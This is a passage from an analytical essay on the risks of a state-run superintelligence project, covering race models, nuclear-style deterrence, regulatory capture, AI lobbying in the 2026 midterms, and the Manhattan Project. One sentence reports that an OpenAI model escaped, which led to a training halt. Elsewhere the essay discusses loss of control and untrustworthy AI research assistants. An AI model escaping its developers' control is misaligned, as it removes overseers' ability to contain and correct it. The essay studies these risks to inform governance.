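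Suppose that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount d. Its score rises by d, which increases its chance of winning by d/m. Winning is worth s to the team, because its AI succeeds with probability s, whereas a rival's victory is worth s × (1 − e). The difference is s × e, so the team gains d × s × e / m from its better chance of winning. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk d of disaster, which costs it d/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss:

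s × e / m = 1/n, so s = m / (n × e)

Safety cannot exceed 1, so the full result is s = min(1, m / (n × e)), which matches the paper's. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous. A wider range of capability makes it safer, because a small shortcut is then less likely to change who wins.

If m = 1, three companies with an enmity of 0.5 choose a safety level of 1/(3 × 0.5), or 0.67, and the chance of disaster is 33 per cent. If two hostile states replace them and enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 1/(2 × 1), or 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Having fewer racers can therefore increase the risk if they are more hostile to each other. The two states would be at least as safe as the three companies only if their enmity was 0.75 or lower.

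The comparison also depends on how many companies the states replace. Five companies with an enmity of 0.5 would choose a safety level of 0.4, which is lower than the two hostile states would choose. In this model, nationalising an industry with many companies could reduce the risk even if it doubled the enmity.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the risk when each team knows only its own capability, and when every team knows all the teams' capabilities. The table applies their formulas with m = 1.

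| Racers | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Three companies | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| Five companies | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two states | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing where the teams stand raises the risk in every row. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to have a chance of winning, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts them to stay ahead. Spies could therefore make a race between two states more dangerous by reporting the other side's progress, even if they stole nothing.

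The model assumes that every team dislikes every other team equally, but American companies probably mind a Chinese success more than they mind each other's. If so, merging the American companies would remove the milder rivalries and leave the strongest one, and the jump from 0.5 to 1 in the example overstates the harm. The model also leaves out theft of technology, sabotage, war, and teams that overestimate their own safety. Nobody has measured enmity, so the percentages only illustrate how risk depends on the number of teams and their hostility.

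The model also leaves out bargaining, because each team chooses its safety level once and alone. A commenter on *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* thought government development might be preferable to a "Wild West of private groups" because two states that deal with each other repeatedly have a chance of agreeing on a treaty. Another replied that governments have "some really scary terminal values", meaning ultimate aims. Both could be right, since two states would find it easier to negotiate than many companies would, but would also have more to fear from each other if the talks failed.

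### The Manhattan Trap

The teams in the model can only respond to a rival by trying to outrun it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) considered what else a frightened state might do. The case for racing assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. Katzke and Futerman argued that if both assumptions are true, a race is extremely dangerous.

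One danger is war. A military advantage over China or Russia would be decisive only if it overcame their nuclear deterrents, so they would see an American project as a threat to their existence. They might attack its data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, betting that a limited strike would not lead to a nuclear exchange. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to advanced AI in which the states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

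They saw only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. The rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing. The state might hide its project, but the data centres, energy use and supply chains would probably give it away. Or the rivals might expect to win, but then the race would have to be so close that nobody would have time to spare for safety. Better security would not solve the problem either, because rivals who could no longer keep up by stealing the research would have more reason to attack.

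The second danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat the world's strongest armies would also threaten the state that built it if it stopped obeying. Katzke and Futerman add that the advantage would be decisive only if the AI improved very fast, because slower progress would give other states time to catch up or intervene. Very fast progress would also leave researchers the least time to develop ways to control the AI.

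The third danger is concentration of power, which also worried Hadshar and Davidson. An American victory could end the democracy the project was supposed to defend.

Whether states can avoid the race depends on how they value the possible outcomes. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. In a trust dilemma, each state prefers to hold back unless it expects the other to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute the prisoner's dilemma view to those who favour racing, and reject it. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence creates a trust dilemma. The numbers below are the two papers' illustrative payoffs to one state.

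| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum) | Trust dilemma (Katzke and Futerman) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| This state races alone | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| This state alone holds back | 0 | 0 |

The important disagreement is over how a state would fare if it raced alone. People who expect a lone racer to win safely rank racing alone above mutual restraint, which makes the rivalry a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman rank racing alone well below mutual restraint because they expect the lone racer to risk war, loss of control and the collapse of its own political system.

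In a trust dilemma, a state can hold back without being certain that its rival will. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. Katzke and Futerman argue that this means inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough. They also think a project to build superintelligence would need enormous data centres, which inspectors could look for because they are hard to hide and easy to tell apart from those used for most civilian AI work.

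Another example in their paper is less encouraging. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build its own if the United States does not. If American leaders think a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as human extinction, they will go ahead, because 10 per cent is less than 20. They would hold back only if they were more than 90 per cent confident that China would hold back too.

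The two examples differ so much partly because the second counts only one danger of racing, loss of control. If war and domestic upheaval raised the total risk from racing to 40 per cent, American leaders would need only 60 per cent confidence in China's restraint. The argument for cooperation is therefore most persuasive to leaders who already take these dangers seriously. Leaders who had founded a project to win a race would be the hardest to persuade.

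### Deterrence by sabotage

Katzke and Futerman treat an attack on a rival's project as a disaster to avoid, but Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the threat of one to prevent a race. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project by disrupting its training runs, launching cyberattacks or, in extreme cases, bombing its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

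Such a threat could make it less attractive for a state to race alone. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the payoff for racing alone would only have to fall from 4 to below 3 for each state to prefer holding back when the other did. A state would face the threat if it seemed likely either to lose control of its AI or to dominate with it. A careful government would therefore have some reason to show its rivals that its precautions were working.

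Deterrence works only if rivals can see what a project is doing, agree on when it has gone too far, and believe that someone will act. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend clear warnings about how a conflict would escalate, more openness about data centres, and keeping them far from cities. But they admit that defining the thresholds is a "wicked" problem, one without clear criteria for success. Unlike a missile launch, which is easy to recognise, a training run that might lead to superintelligence could look much like one that produces a better programming assistant.

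Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would carry out the threat. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless activity, especially while policymakers think of superintelligence as science fiction. They also doubt that cyberattacks alone would work. Leaders might take the risk if a rival's AI was clearly going through an intelligence explosion, but by then they might have very little time to act.

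The threat of sabotage could also encourage the behaviour it was meant to prevent. A project that expected an attack would have reason to hide, protect its data centres, and finish before its rivals were ready to strike. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to keep competing in other ways, for example by making more AI chips and adopting AI weapons. States would then compete hard just below a limit that nobody had clearly defined.

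### Is there a race?

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, agree with Katzke and Futerman that a race could cause a war or a loss of control. The third of their "triple" risks is that the United States might lose. A country that starts a race because it fears falling behind has no guarantee of winning, and it may push its rival to try harder.

They doubt that China is currently racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China does not appear, at least in public, to be talking or acting as if it wants to get there first. The United States has been inconsistent too, repeatedly loosening its controls on advanced chip exports to China. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that "US-associated actors" had constructed and promoted almost all of the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence.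 Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in policies that favour competition.

A government's public behaviour is weak evidence of what it is doing in secret. But if a state launches a crash programme because it wrongly believes China is racing, China might feel compelled to respond, and the state may create the rival it feared. The Manhattan Project's founders acted on a similarly uncertain fear of a German bomb. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may make sense if the other side is certain to race, but they argue that such certainty is implausible and that a state's conduct affects what its rival does.

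It is also uncertain how much a state would gain by building AGI first. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, examines whether AGI would change the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power in more hands. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues in one of the papers that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures that protect submarines and mobile missiles. If he is right, the state that comes second would keep its nuclear deterrent. It would then have much less reason to cut corners on safety, provided its leaders believed the deterrent would survive. Leaders who wrongly feared a disarming first strike might still be quick to use their weapons in a crisis.

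### Would a large lead buy time for safety?

Supporters of racing reply that the best protection against a careless rival is to be far ahead of it. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to use part of its lead for safety. He expected it to do this during the intelligence explosion and then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. Shulman and Armstrong had earlier considered a similar idea, that a state with a decisive advantage from early AI systems might enforce safety rules on everyone else and "go slow" on the next steps.

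The race model partly supports this, because a large enough lead would let the winner take every precaution but an ordinary lead would not. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.2, while a lead of 1 allows complete safety. When m = 1, the average lead between two teams is a third, which gives the 67 per cent risk in the table.

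Racing to gain a lead also reduces the time available for safety research. Suppose that without a race the United States would reach the dangerous stage in six years and China in seven, and that with a race they would reach it in three and five. The race doubles the American lead from one year to two, but takes away three years of earlier research. Even if the United States uses its whole lead for safety, it has five years before China reaches that stage, instead of seven.

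That could still be a good exchange. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the argument that alignment research depends on progress at the frontier, because results from weaker systems may not apply to stronger ones and because advanced AI could do some of the research itself. On this view, one late year of alignment research might be more useful than three early ones. The late year is much less useful if researchers cannot trust the AI systems that help them, or if someone steals the weights and the lead disappears before anyone has used it.

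A lead large enough to allow a long pause may also provoke an attack. By Katzke and Futerman's reasoning, China would tolerate an American project only while it thought it had a good chance of winning, and the United States' lead would then be too small for it to wait. Rendall and colleagues note that Aschenbrenner seems to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war, and could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses.

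A state can relax about its rivals only once it has a decisive advantage, but to get one it must first build a system powerful enough to be dangerous. The most useful time to pause is just before building that system, when a rival could still overtake. Shulman and Armstrong's proposal to "go slow" depends on the early systems not causing a catastrophe, so it would help only with later steps.

The government would also have to be willing to use its lead for safety. In September 2026 Trump said the United States was leading China "and all others", and within weeks Clayton, his choice to head the Super Intelligence Force, rejected a pause because other countries would carry on. This shows that leaders can believe they are ahead and still treat their rivals as a reason not to stop. It is only a partial test of Aschenbrenner's argument, since he wanted to use the lead during an intelligence explosion,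 and Clayton may not have thought one was under way.

Rendall and colleagues wrote that the Trump administration had shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. The Force's December deadlines on monitoring alignment are slight evidence against that judgement, but they do not specify how far ahead the United States would have to be before it slowed down. A government that meant to use its lead for safety could decide before its project began how large the lead must be, who would measure it and who could order the pause.

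## How do special interests bend a government programme?

A state project could start with clear rules on when to pause and lose them over several years of budgets, contracts and appointments, even if nobody involved wanted a catastrophe. A special interest is a group that gains much from a public decision whose costs are spread thinly across many other people. Most such groups would ask for something modest, such as one fewer test or a data centre in a particular state. Economists and political scientists have long studied why governments grant such requests.

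### Concentrated gains and scattered costs

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups are more likely than large ones to organise to defend their interests. Members benefit from a group's success even if they did nothing to bring it about, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. In a small group, one member may gain enough to make funding the whole effort alone worthwhile. In a very large group, no single contribution makes a noticeable difference, so Olson expected such a group to stay unorganised unless it could coerce its members or offer them something extra for joining.

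Suppose a government decision is worth 1 billion dollars to one contractor and costs each of 300 million citizens 10 dollars. The citizens lose 3 billion dollars in total, so the country has a net loss of 2 billion. The contractor would gladly spend 20 million dollars on lobbying that raised the chance of a favourable decision by five percentage points, because that increase is worth 50 million. A citizen whose letter lowered the chance by one in a million would save an average of a thousandth of a cent, so only the contractor has reason to lobby.

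In a superintelligence project, citizens would bear a risk rather than a financial cost. Suppose that skipping a safety test saves the contractor 1 billion dollars and adds one chance in 10,000 of a catastrophe that kills everyone. If a life is worth 10 million dollars, a little less than American agencies assume when they judge safety rules, each citizen loses the equivalent of 1,000 dollars and the country loses 300 billion. A letter to Congress with one chance in a million of changing the decision would still be worth only a tenth of a cent to its writer. Citizens can also find out about a 10-dollar tax, but people inside the project might be the only ones who knew that it had skipped the test.

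### Capture of the regulator

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. He wrote that an industry might want subsidies, barriers against new competitors, control over rival or complementary products, and fixed prices from the state, and that it offers politicians votes and money in return. His best-known example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines to start up since 1938. He also compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, which tended to be looser where farmers owned many trucks and where railways carried freight over distances too long for trucks to compete.

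Stigler wrote about agencies that regulate private firms, but a superintelligence project might both buy from AI companies and judge their work. The Atomic Energy Commission once had this double role with nuclear power.

Safety rules can keep out competitors. A rule that only government-certified data centres may train large models could be a sensible precaution, but it would also shut out any company without one. A captured project might therefore look strict, because it was very strict with outsiders, while being lenient with the companies it already depended on.

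### Bargaining between agencies

People often explain a government's behaviour as if it were one person choosing the best means to an end. *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison's study of the Cuban missile crisis, adds two other explanations. Large organisations follow their own routines, and officials with different responsibilities bargain with one another, so the result may be a policy that none of them would have chosen alone. Allison quoted a Washington saying, "where you stand depends on where you sit", meaning that an official's position on a policy depends on the office they hold.

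One of his examples is a delay in finding the Soviet missiles. On 4 October 1962 an intelligence committee decided to send a U-2 spy plane over western Cuba. The Defense Department wanted a uniformed air force officer to fly it in case the Cubans shot it down, the CIA regarded the flight as its own operation, and the State Department pressed for something less risky. The flight that photographed the missiles took place on 14 October, with an air force pilot in a CIA plane. The agencies all wanted to know what was in Cuba, but they lost several days, partly because they disagreed over who should fly.

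A similar dispute in a superintelligence project could appear to be about whether a model is safe but really be about who controls it. Bargaining also tends to produce compromises, which work better for setting budgets than for deciding how long to test a model. If the safety staff want six months to examine a model and the armed services want none, they might settle on three. But if the dangerous behaviour shows up only in the fifth month, three months of testing would miss it.

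The Super Intelligence Force, which must reconcile the views of competing Cabinet factions, has already divided its work among agencies. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, Emil Michael of the Pentagon leads a committee on reporting and response, Scott Kupor of the personnel office leads one on critical infrastructure, and Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission leads one on law enforcement and responsibility. None of these committees is named for alignment, which leaves control of models to the science advisers' study.

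### Experts and their overseers

In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, delegates decisions to another, the agent, who has different aims and knows more about the work. Michael Jensen and William Meckling analysed it in *Theory of the Firm* (1976), with a company's owner as the principal and its manager as the agent. They identified three costs: what the principal spends on monitoring the agent, what the agent spends on proving good faith, and the loss that remains because neither measure works perfectly.

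In a state project, a minister or general would be the principal and the engineers would be the agents. Suppose a contractor can save 50 million dollars by running a shallow safety test instead of a thorough one, and an auditor has a 10 per cent chance of noticing. A contractor who cares only about money will run the thorough test only if the penalty for being caught exceeds 500 million dollars. If better auditors caught half the shallow tests, the penalty would only have to exceed 100 million.

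The government might find either penalty hard to impose. If only one company can build the model, a fine that cripples the company would also hold up the project, and the company knows this. Independent auditors are scarce too, since most people who can judge a frontier model have worked for the companies that make them or hope to.

A superintelligence project would have a second version of the problem, because the AI would know more than the engineers. Officials would depend on engineers to tell them whether the system was trustworthy, and the engineers would increasingly depend on AI systems to help them find out.

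### What each group would want

| Group | Decision it would want changed | Safety goal at stake | Main mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors that build data centres and supply chips | Whether spending stops during a pause | Stopping when the project cannot assure safety | Olson's concentrated gains |
| Legislators with project sites in their districts | Whether to close a site that is hard to guard | Preventing misuse through stolen weights | Olson's concentrated gains |
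| Armed services | How soon a model enters weapons and war planning | Keeping the AI under human control | Bargaining between agencies |
| Intelligence agencies | Whether to use a new hacking ability before outsiders have examined it | Preventing catastrophic misuse | Bargaining, and knowledge that overseers lack |
| AI companies that supply the staff | Who judges the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough | Human control, and stopping | Capture, and knowledge that overseers lack |

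Contractors and legislators would probably talk about jobs, as NASA's contractors and their allies in Congress often have, and say little about alignment. A contractor with a half-finished data centre might accept a pause in training as long as construction continued, but the project would then come out of the pause with more computing power and more pressure to use it.

The armed services already want AI quickly. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has ordered faster but riskier ways of buying new technology, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). Emile Ayoub of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, told the magazine that the leading AI companies had gained influence by describing heavy regulation as a danger to national security. Since the military and its suppliers both want speed, a project's safety staff would have to argue with both.

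Intelligence agencies could have a respectable reason to use the project's models early. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that the United States should make its project part of an offensive effort to disrupt similar projects abroad, and fold new capabilities "quickly and efficiently" into such operations to buy time. A successful operation might buy time for safety research, but an agency that has come to rely on a model will resist switching it off. It will also want to keep its methods secret, including from people who could have told it that the model was unreliable.

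The same work doubts that the AI laboratories can adopt the security culture such a project needs, yet any state project would need their staff. The government's Tech Force, which recruits from Silicon Valley, shows the difficulty on a small scale. Kupor promised its recruits career opportunities "in both public service and the private sector", according to The Washington Stand's *New Trump ‘Tech Force’ to Recruit Silicon Valley Stars* (2025). An engineer who hopes to join a laboratory in two years has a reason not to fail its model today. But former laboratory engineers are also the people most likely to notice a misleading test.

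These groups can all present their requests as patriotic. In an opinion article for the AI Now Institute, Glickman, Kak and Myers West wrote that the logic of an arms race makes any restraint on AI companies look like blocking the Apollo programme or the Manhattan Project. That argument would be even easier to make about a state-owned project.

Some special interests would support the safety goals. An intelligence agency would want the model weights well guarded, and a company that sells safety tests would want more testing. Protection against theft would probably get more support than the authority to pause the project, because companies would win contracts to provide guards and secure buildings but would mostly lose contracts in a pause.

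### Election spending in 2026

The midterms of November 2026 were the first large test of AI money in congressional elections. Two opposing networks of super PACs, which can spend without limit on elections but may not coordinate with candidates, took part. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million, and Public First, which wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* noted that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz back Leading the Future. Public First's donors include Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that his company, Anthropic, gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition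 that none of the money be spent on elections.

According to Sledge, the model for such groups is to build up a huge fund, use it to punish candidates who favour regulation, and reward friends in both parties. Punishing one candidate may frighten many others. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, was chosen as the example. Leading the Future spent 8 million dollars against him, and he lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. But Public First spent 15 million supporting him, so his defeat does not show that the side that spends more wins.

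Of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won, but many of them held safe seats and would have won anyway. The group spent the most in the general election on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost in a heavily Republican state despite more than 4.1 million dollars of support. Public First backed 17 candidates, of whom 10 won. Some winners also disappointed their backers. Leading the Future spent over 2 million dollars on advertising for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and supported state AI regulation that the group's funders oppose.

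The money may be more useful for blocking laws than for passing them. A bill has to get through the House, the Senate and the president, and NDTV Profit pointed out that a determined opponent needs to stop or dilute it at only one of these points. A state project would probably need an act of Congress to set up a safety body that could pause the work and that a president could not remove at will. A company that wanted the decision to stay within the executive branch would only have to prevent a vote.

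The side defending everyone's safety was able to match the spending of the side defending an industry, which a simple reading of Olson would not predict. Public First's backers include Amodei and Anthropic, who can give far more than an ordinary worried citizen. This fits Olson's observation that a group can act when one member cares enough to pay much of the cost alone. Safety advocacy therefore depends partly on donors who have their own views to protect and, in Anthropic's case, products.

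NDTV Profit reported that two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would harm society more than help it, and that 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. People who live near a data centre can see it, and may blame it for their electricity bills. If a test were skipped in a classified building, the public would not know about it, so opposition would be much harder to organise.

### Public shares in AI companies

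The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported that OpenAI was in early talks in July 2026 about giving the American government a 5 per cent stake. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reported that the stake might be from 1 to 5 per cent, and that the company would donate the shares to a Public Wealth Fund that paid its returns directly to citizens. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a fund that would take a half stake in each of the leading AI companies through a one-time tax payable in stock. The government would get voting shares and board seats, which it could use to block decisions that harmed the public.

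The usual objection is that a government that owns shares in a company profits from what it regulates. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, noted the risk of regulatory conflicts, and the publisher Steve Forbes complained that government ownership would blur the line between regulator and participant.

Public ownership could give every citizen a small, visible reason to oppose a pause. OpenAI was then worth about 852 billion dollars. If a six-month pause cut that by a fifth, a 5 per cent public stake would lose about 8.5 billion dollars, or about 28 dollars for each of 300 million citizens. A 50 per cent stake would lose about 85 billion, or about 284 dollars each. If a fund paid its returns to citizens, they might notice the smaller payment but would not notice the catastrophe that the pause had perhaps prevented.

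OpenAI's offer would change less than the objection suggests, because the state already has a financial interest in the company. The federal government taxes corporate profits at 21 per cent, so it would gain from OpenAI's success even if it owned no shares. Holding a stake in only one laboratory might be the more serious problem. The Free Press Journal reported that Anthropic was not discussing a donation of its own, and a government that owned part of OpenAI but none of Anthropic might be tempted to treat them differently.

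Sanders's plan would create a larger conflict of interest, but it would also give the government power to act against it. Government directors could vote for a pause even if it lowered the value of the public's shares. Their votes would depend on who appointed them and whether that politician had promised voters a dividend.

### Evidence of capture at the Super Intelligence Force

The Force's membership is easy to criticise. Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz (Mint, *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*), which backs the main political fund against AI regulation. The chair, Jay Clayton, used to head the board of the investment company Apollo Global Management (Financial Express, *Who is Jay Clayton?*). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

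Hindustan Times listed two outside participants, the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the venture capitalist David Sacks, who coordinated AI policy for the White House until March 2026. Rice advises on national security and Sacks on technology. Clayton told CNBC that Sacks will also lead the study of AI risks. SpaceDaily described a New York Times investigation into Sacks's investments in technology companies that benefit from White House support for AI. Sacks dismissed it as an "anti-truth" hit job.

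None of this proves capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the economic historian David Moss warned that people often allege it on weak evidence, such as a rule that an industry likes or an official who once worked in it. They define capture as an industry repeatedly and deliberately diverting regulation from the public interest to its own. An accuser therefore has to say what the public interest required, then show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted and that the industry did something that could plausibly have caused the move.

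The first point is the strongest part of the case against the Force. Under the White House Accord each company hires its own auditors, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, and it is reasonable to think that the public interest requires auditors the companies do not choose. The other two points are much weaker. Trump opposed AI regulation before the Force existed, and NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* gives his reason as competition with China. Clayton likewise said that "the risk of not being first is high". Both men may simply believe this. The industry did not seem to be directing events either. Four people from the technology sector told POLITICO that the sector had received no broad notice of the Force before Trump announced it, according to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian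 report.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, in which the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, in which an industry reduces the regulation's benefits without eliminating them. Even if the AI companies influence the Force, its deadlines for internal controls are probably better than none.

Companies could also influence officials without paying them, and this would be harder to detect. In the same volume, the legal scholar James Kwak described cultural capture, in which officials adopt an industry's outlook because they respect its people and spend time with them. Officials in a secret AI project would have few experts to talk to outside the companies, and might adopt the companies' view of how much risk is normal.

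### Would shared danger restrain insiders?

The best objection to this line of argument is that insiders would die in a catastrophe like everybody else. In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), Olson observed that a group with 1 per cent of a country's income bears only about 1 per cent of the waste it causes, so it can profit from policies that impoverish the country. A contractor who helped cause extinction, however, would lose his own life and his children's along with the money.

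That gives insiders a strong reason to care about the risk, but only in proportion to how large they believe it is. Suppose two officials would each accept a 1 per cent chance of death to see the project succeed. One puts the chance of disaster at 5 per cent and wants to stop, while the other puts it at 0.1 per cent and wants to continue. No experiment can yet show which of them is right. The government is likely to put the second official in charge, because the first keeps asking to halt the work and may resign. Over time the project could fill up with people who sincerely think it is safe.

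Their interests can also influence their estimates. A laboratory head whose company depends on the next model has a strong incentive to believe the reassuring interpretation of an ambiguous test result. He may well believe it sincerely enough to live next to the data centre.

Even someone who estimates the risk accurately might accept too much of it. Some people accept a 0.1 per cent risk of death for a career they love. Applied to 8 billion people, that risk amounts to 8 million expected deaths, but the person who accepts it feels mainly his own share. Risks also accumulate. If the armed services, contractors and laboratories together win 100 small concessions, each adding an independent 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe, the total chance is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. Perhaps none of them would have agreed to a risk that large if it had been proposed all at once.

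Fear does seem to restrain developers once a danger is obvious. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them escaped, although the delay was costly. A project that waited for such a warning would be relying on the first serious failure being survivable.

Shared danger also doesn't protect against some kinds of misuse. An official who helped a president use an obedient superintelligence against his opponents might expect to end up safer and much more powerful.

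## What does the nuclear weapons record show?

The Manhattan Project is the closest precedent for a government-led Singularity project, and shared danger made the builders of the first atomic bomb check their work. At its peak, the project employed about a thousandth of the American population (Ord 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*). Officials kept some of the safety and moral aims of the project and the programmes that followed it, and dropped others.

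### Could the bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met in Berkeley under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later ran the Los Alamos laboratory. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what a nuclear explosion would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy if they collide hard enough. If the heated air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost it by radiation, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

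Oppenheimer took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, did a first calculation. He recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" in a 1991 interview that Horgan transcribed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Teller later had Emil Konopinski do a more thorough calculation at Los Alamos.

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a laboratory report, LA-602, in August 1946:

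- Wherever they were unsure, they chose the most dangerous assumption. For example, they supposed that nitrogen nuclei would react about as often as their size allowed.
- They compared the energy these reactions would produce with the energy that hot electrons would radiate away. The losses exceeded the gains at every temperature.
- The margin was thinnest just above 100 billion degrees, where the losses were still about 1.6 times the gains. No bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature.

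The 1946 Los Alamos report "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" concluded that a nuclear explosion was unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, but recommended further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. By then the United States had exploded five bombs.

LA-602 gives no probability of disaster. The figure people usually quote comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had talked to Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her as writing that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculations put it slightly lower. Horgan gives Buck's figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition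 was simply impossible. The documents therefore support a ratio of energy losses to gains and, through a second-hand recollection, a threshold for stopping the project, but not a calculated probability.

If Compton did apply that threshold, he accepted, on other people's behalf, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so that risk equals about 7,000 expected deaths.

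Ord credits the physicists with taking the danger seriously but criticises the conditions under which they checked it. Secrecy ruled out external review, and the scientists wanted the bomb to work. He thinks the project could have asked a separate team to repeat the analysis, or told a "red team" to argue for stopping.

He also points to Castle Bravo, a 1954 US hydrogen bomb test with an expected yield of 5 megatons. The Los Alamos scientists had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel, lithium-7, would contribute nothing. It contributed more than the other form, and the explosion was three times as large as predicted. An error of that size would have used up the smallest margin in LA-602, though not the much larger margin at temperatures a bomb could reach.

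The Manhattan Project's conclusion that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere has held up. Inside Science reports that Bethe defended it in public after the war, and that the Livermore weapons laboratory reviewed the question in the 1970s and called ignition "completely impossible". The project's leaders were right, but no outsider could confirm this until after the leaders had taken the risk.

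### Secrecy and Soviet spies

General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge of the project, wanted each worker to know only what his own job required. This policy, called compartmentalisation, limits what any one spy can steal. It also slows research, because people cannot correct mistakes they never hear about. Oppenheimer resisted it and won considerable openness within Los Alamos, according to an opinion article in Truthout.

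The policy did not keep the bomb from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave the Soviets detailed knowledge of implosion, the method of squeezing a plutonium core until it explodes. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, also gave them information about the design. Ord notes that espionage also corrected a Soviet error in reactor design. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was nearly a copy of the American plutonium bomb.

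Secrecy worked better against Americans who might have supervised the Manhattan Project than against Soviet intelligence, which learned of the Allied bomb work in 1941. In 1943 Harry Truman, who led a Senate committee on waste in war spending, dropped his questions about the project's factories when the Secretary of War asked him to. He received his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, thirteen days after he became president.

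It also delayed the work. Britain sent the United States a report in 1941 explaining how to build a uranium bomb. Lyman Briggs, who then ran the small American programme, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, a visiting Australian physicist, had to tell them what it contained.

### After the German threat faded

Many Manhattan Project scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, had persuaded himself that the Allies needed a bomb only to deter Hitler from using one. According to the Federation of American Scientists, British atomic scientists learned as early as the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb. They apparently made little effort to tell their American colleagues, who did not accept what they did hear. By the end of 1944, an Allied intelligence mission had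 found German papers in Strasbourg that also indicated Germany would not get a bomb.

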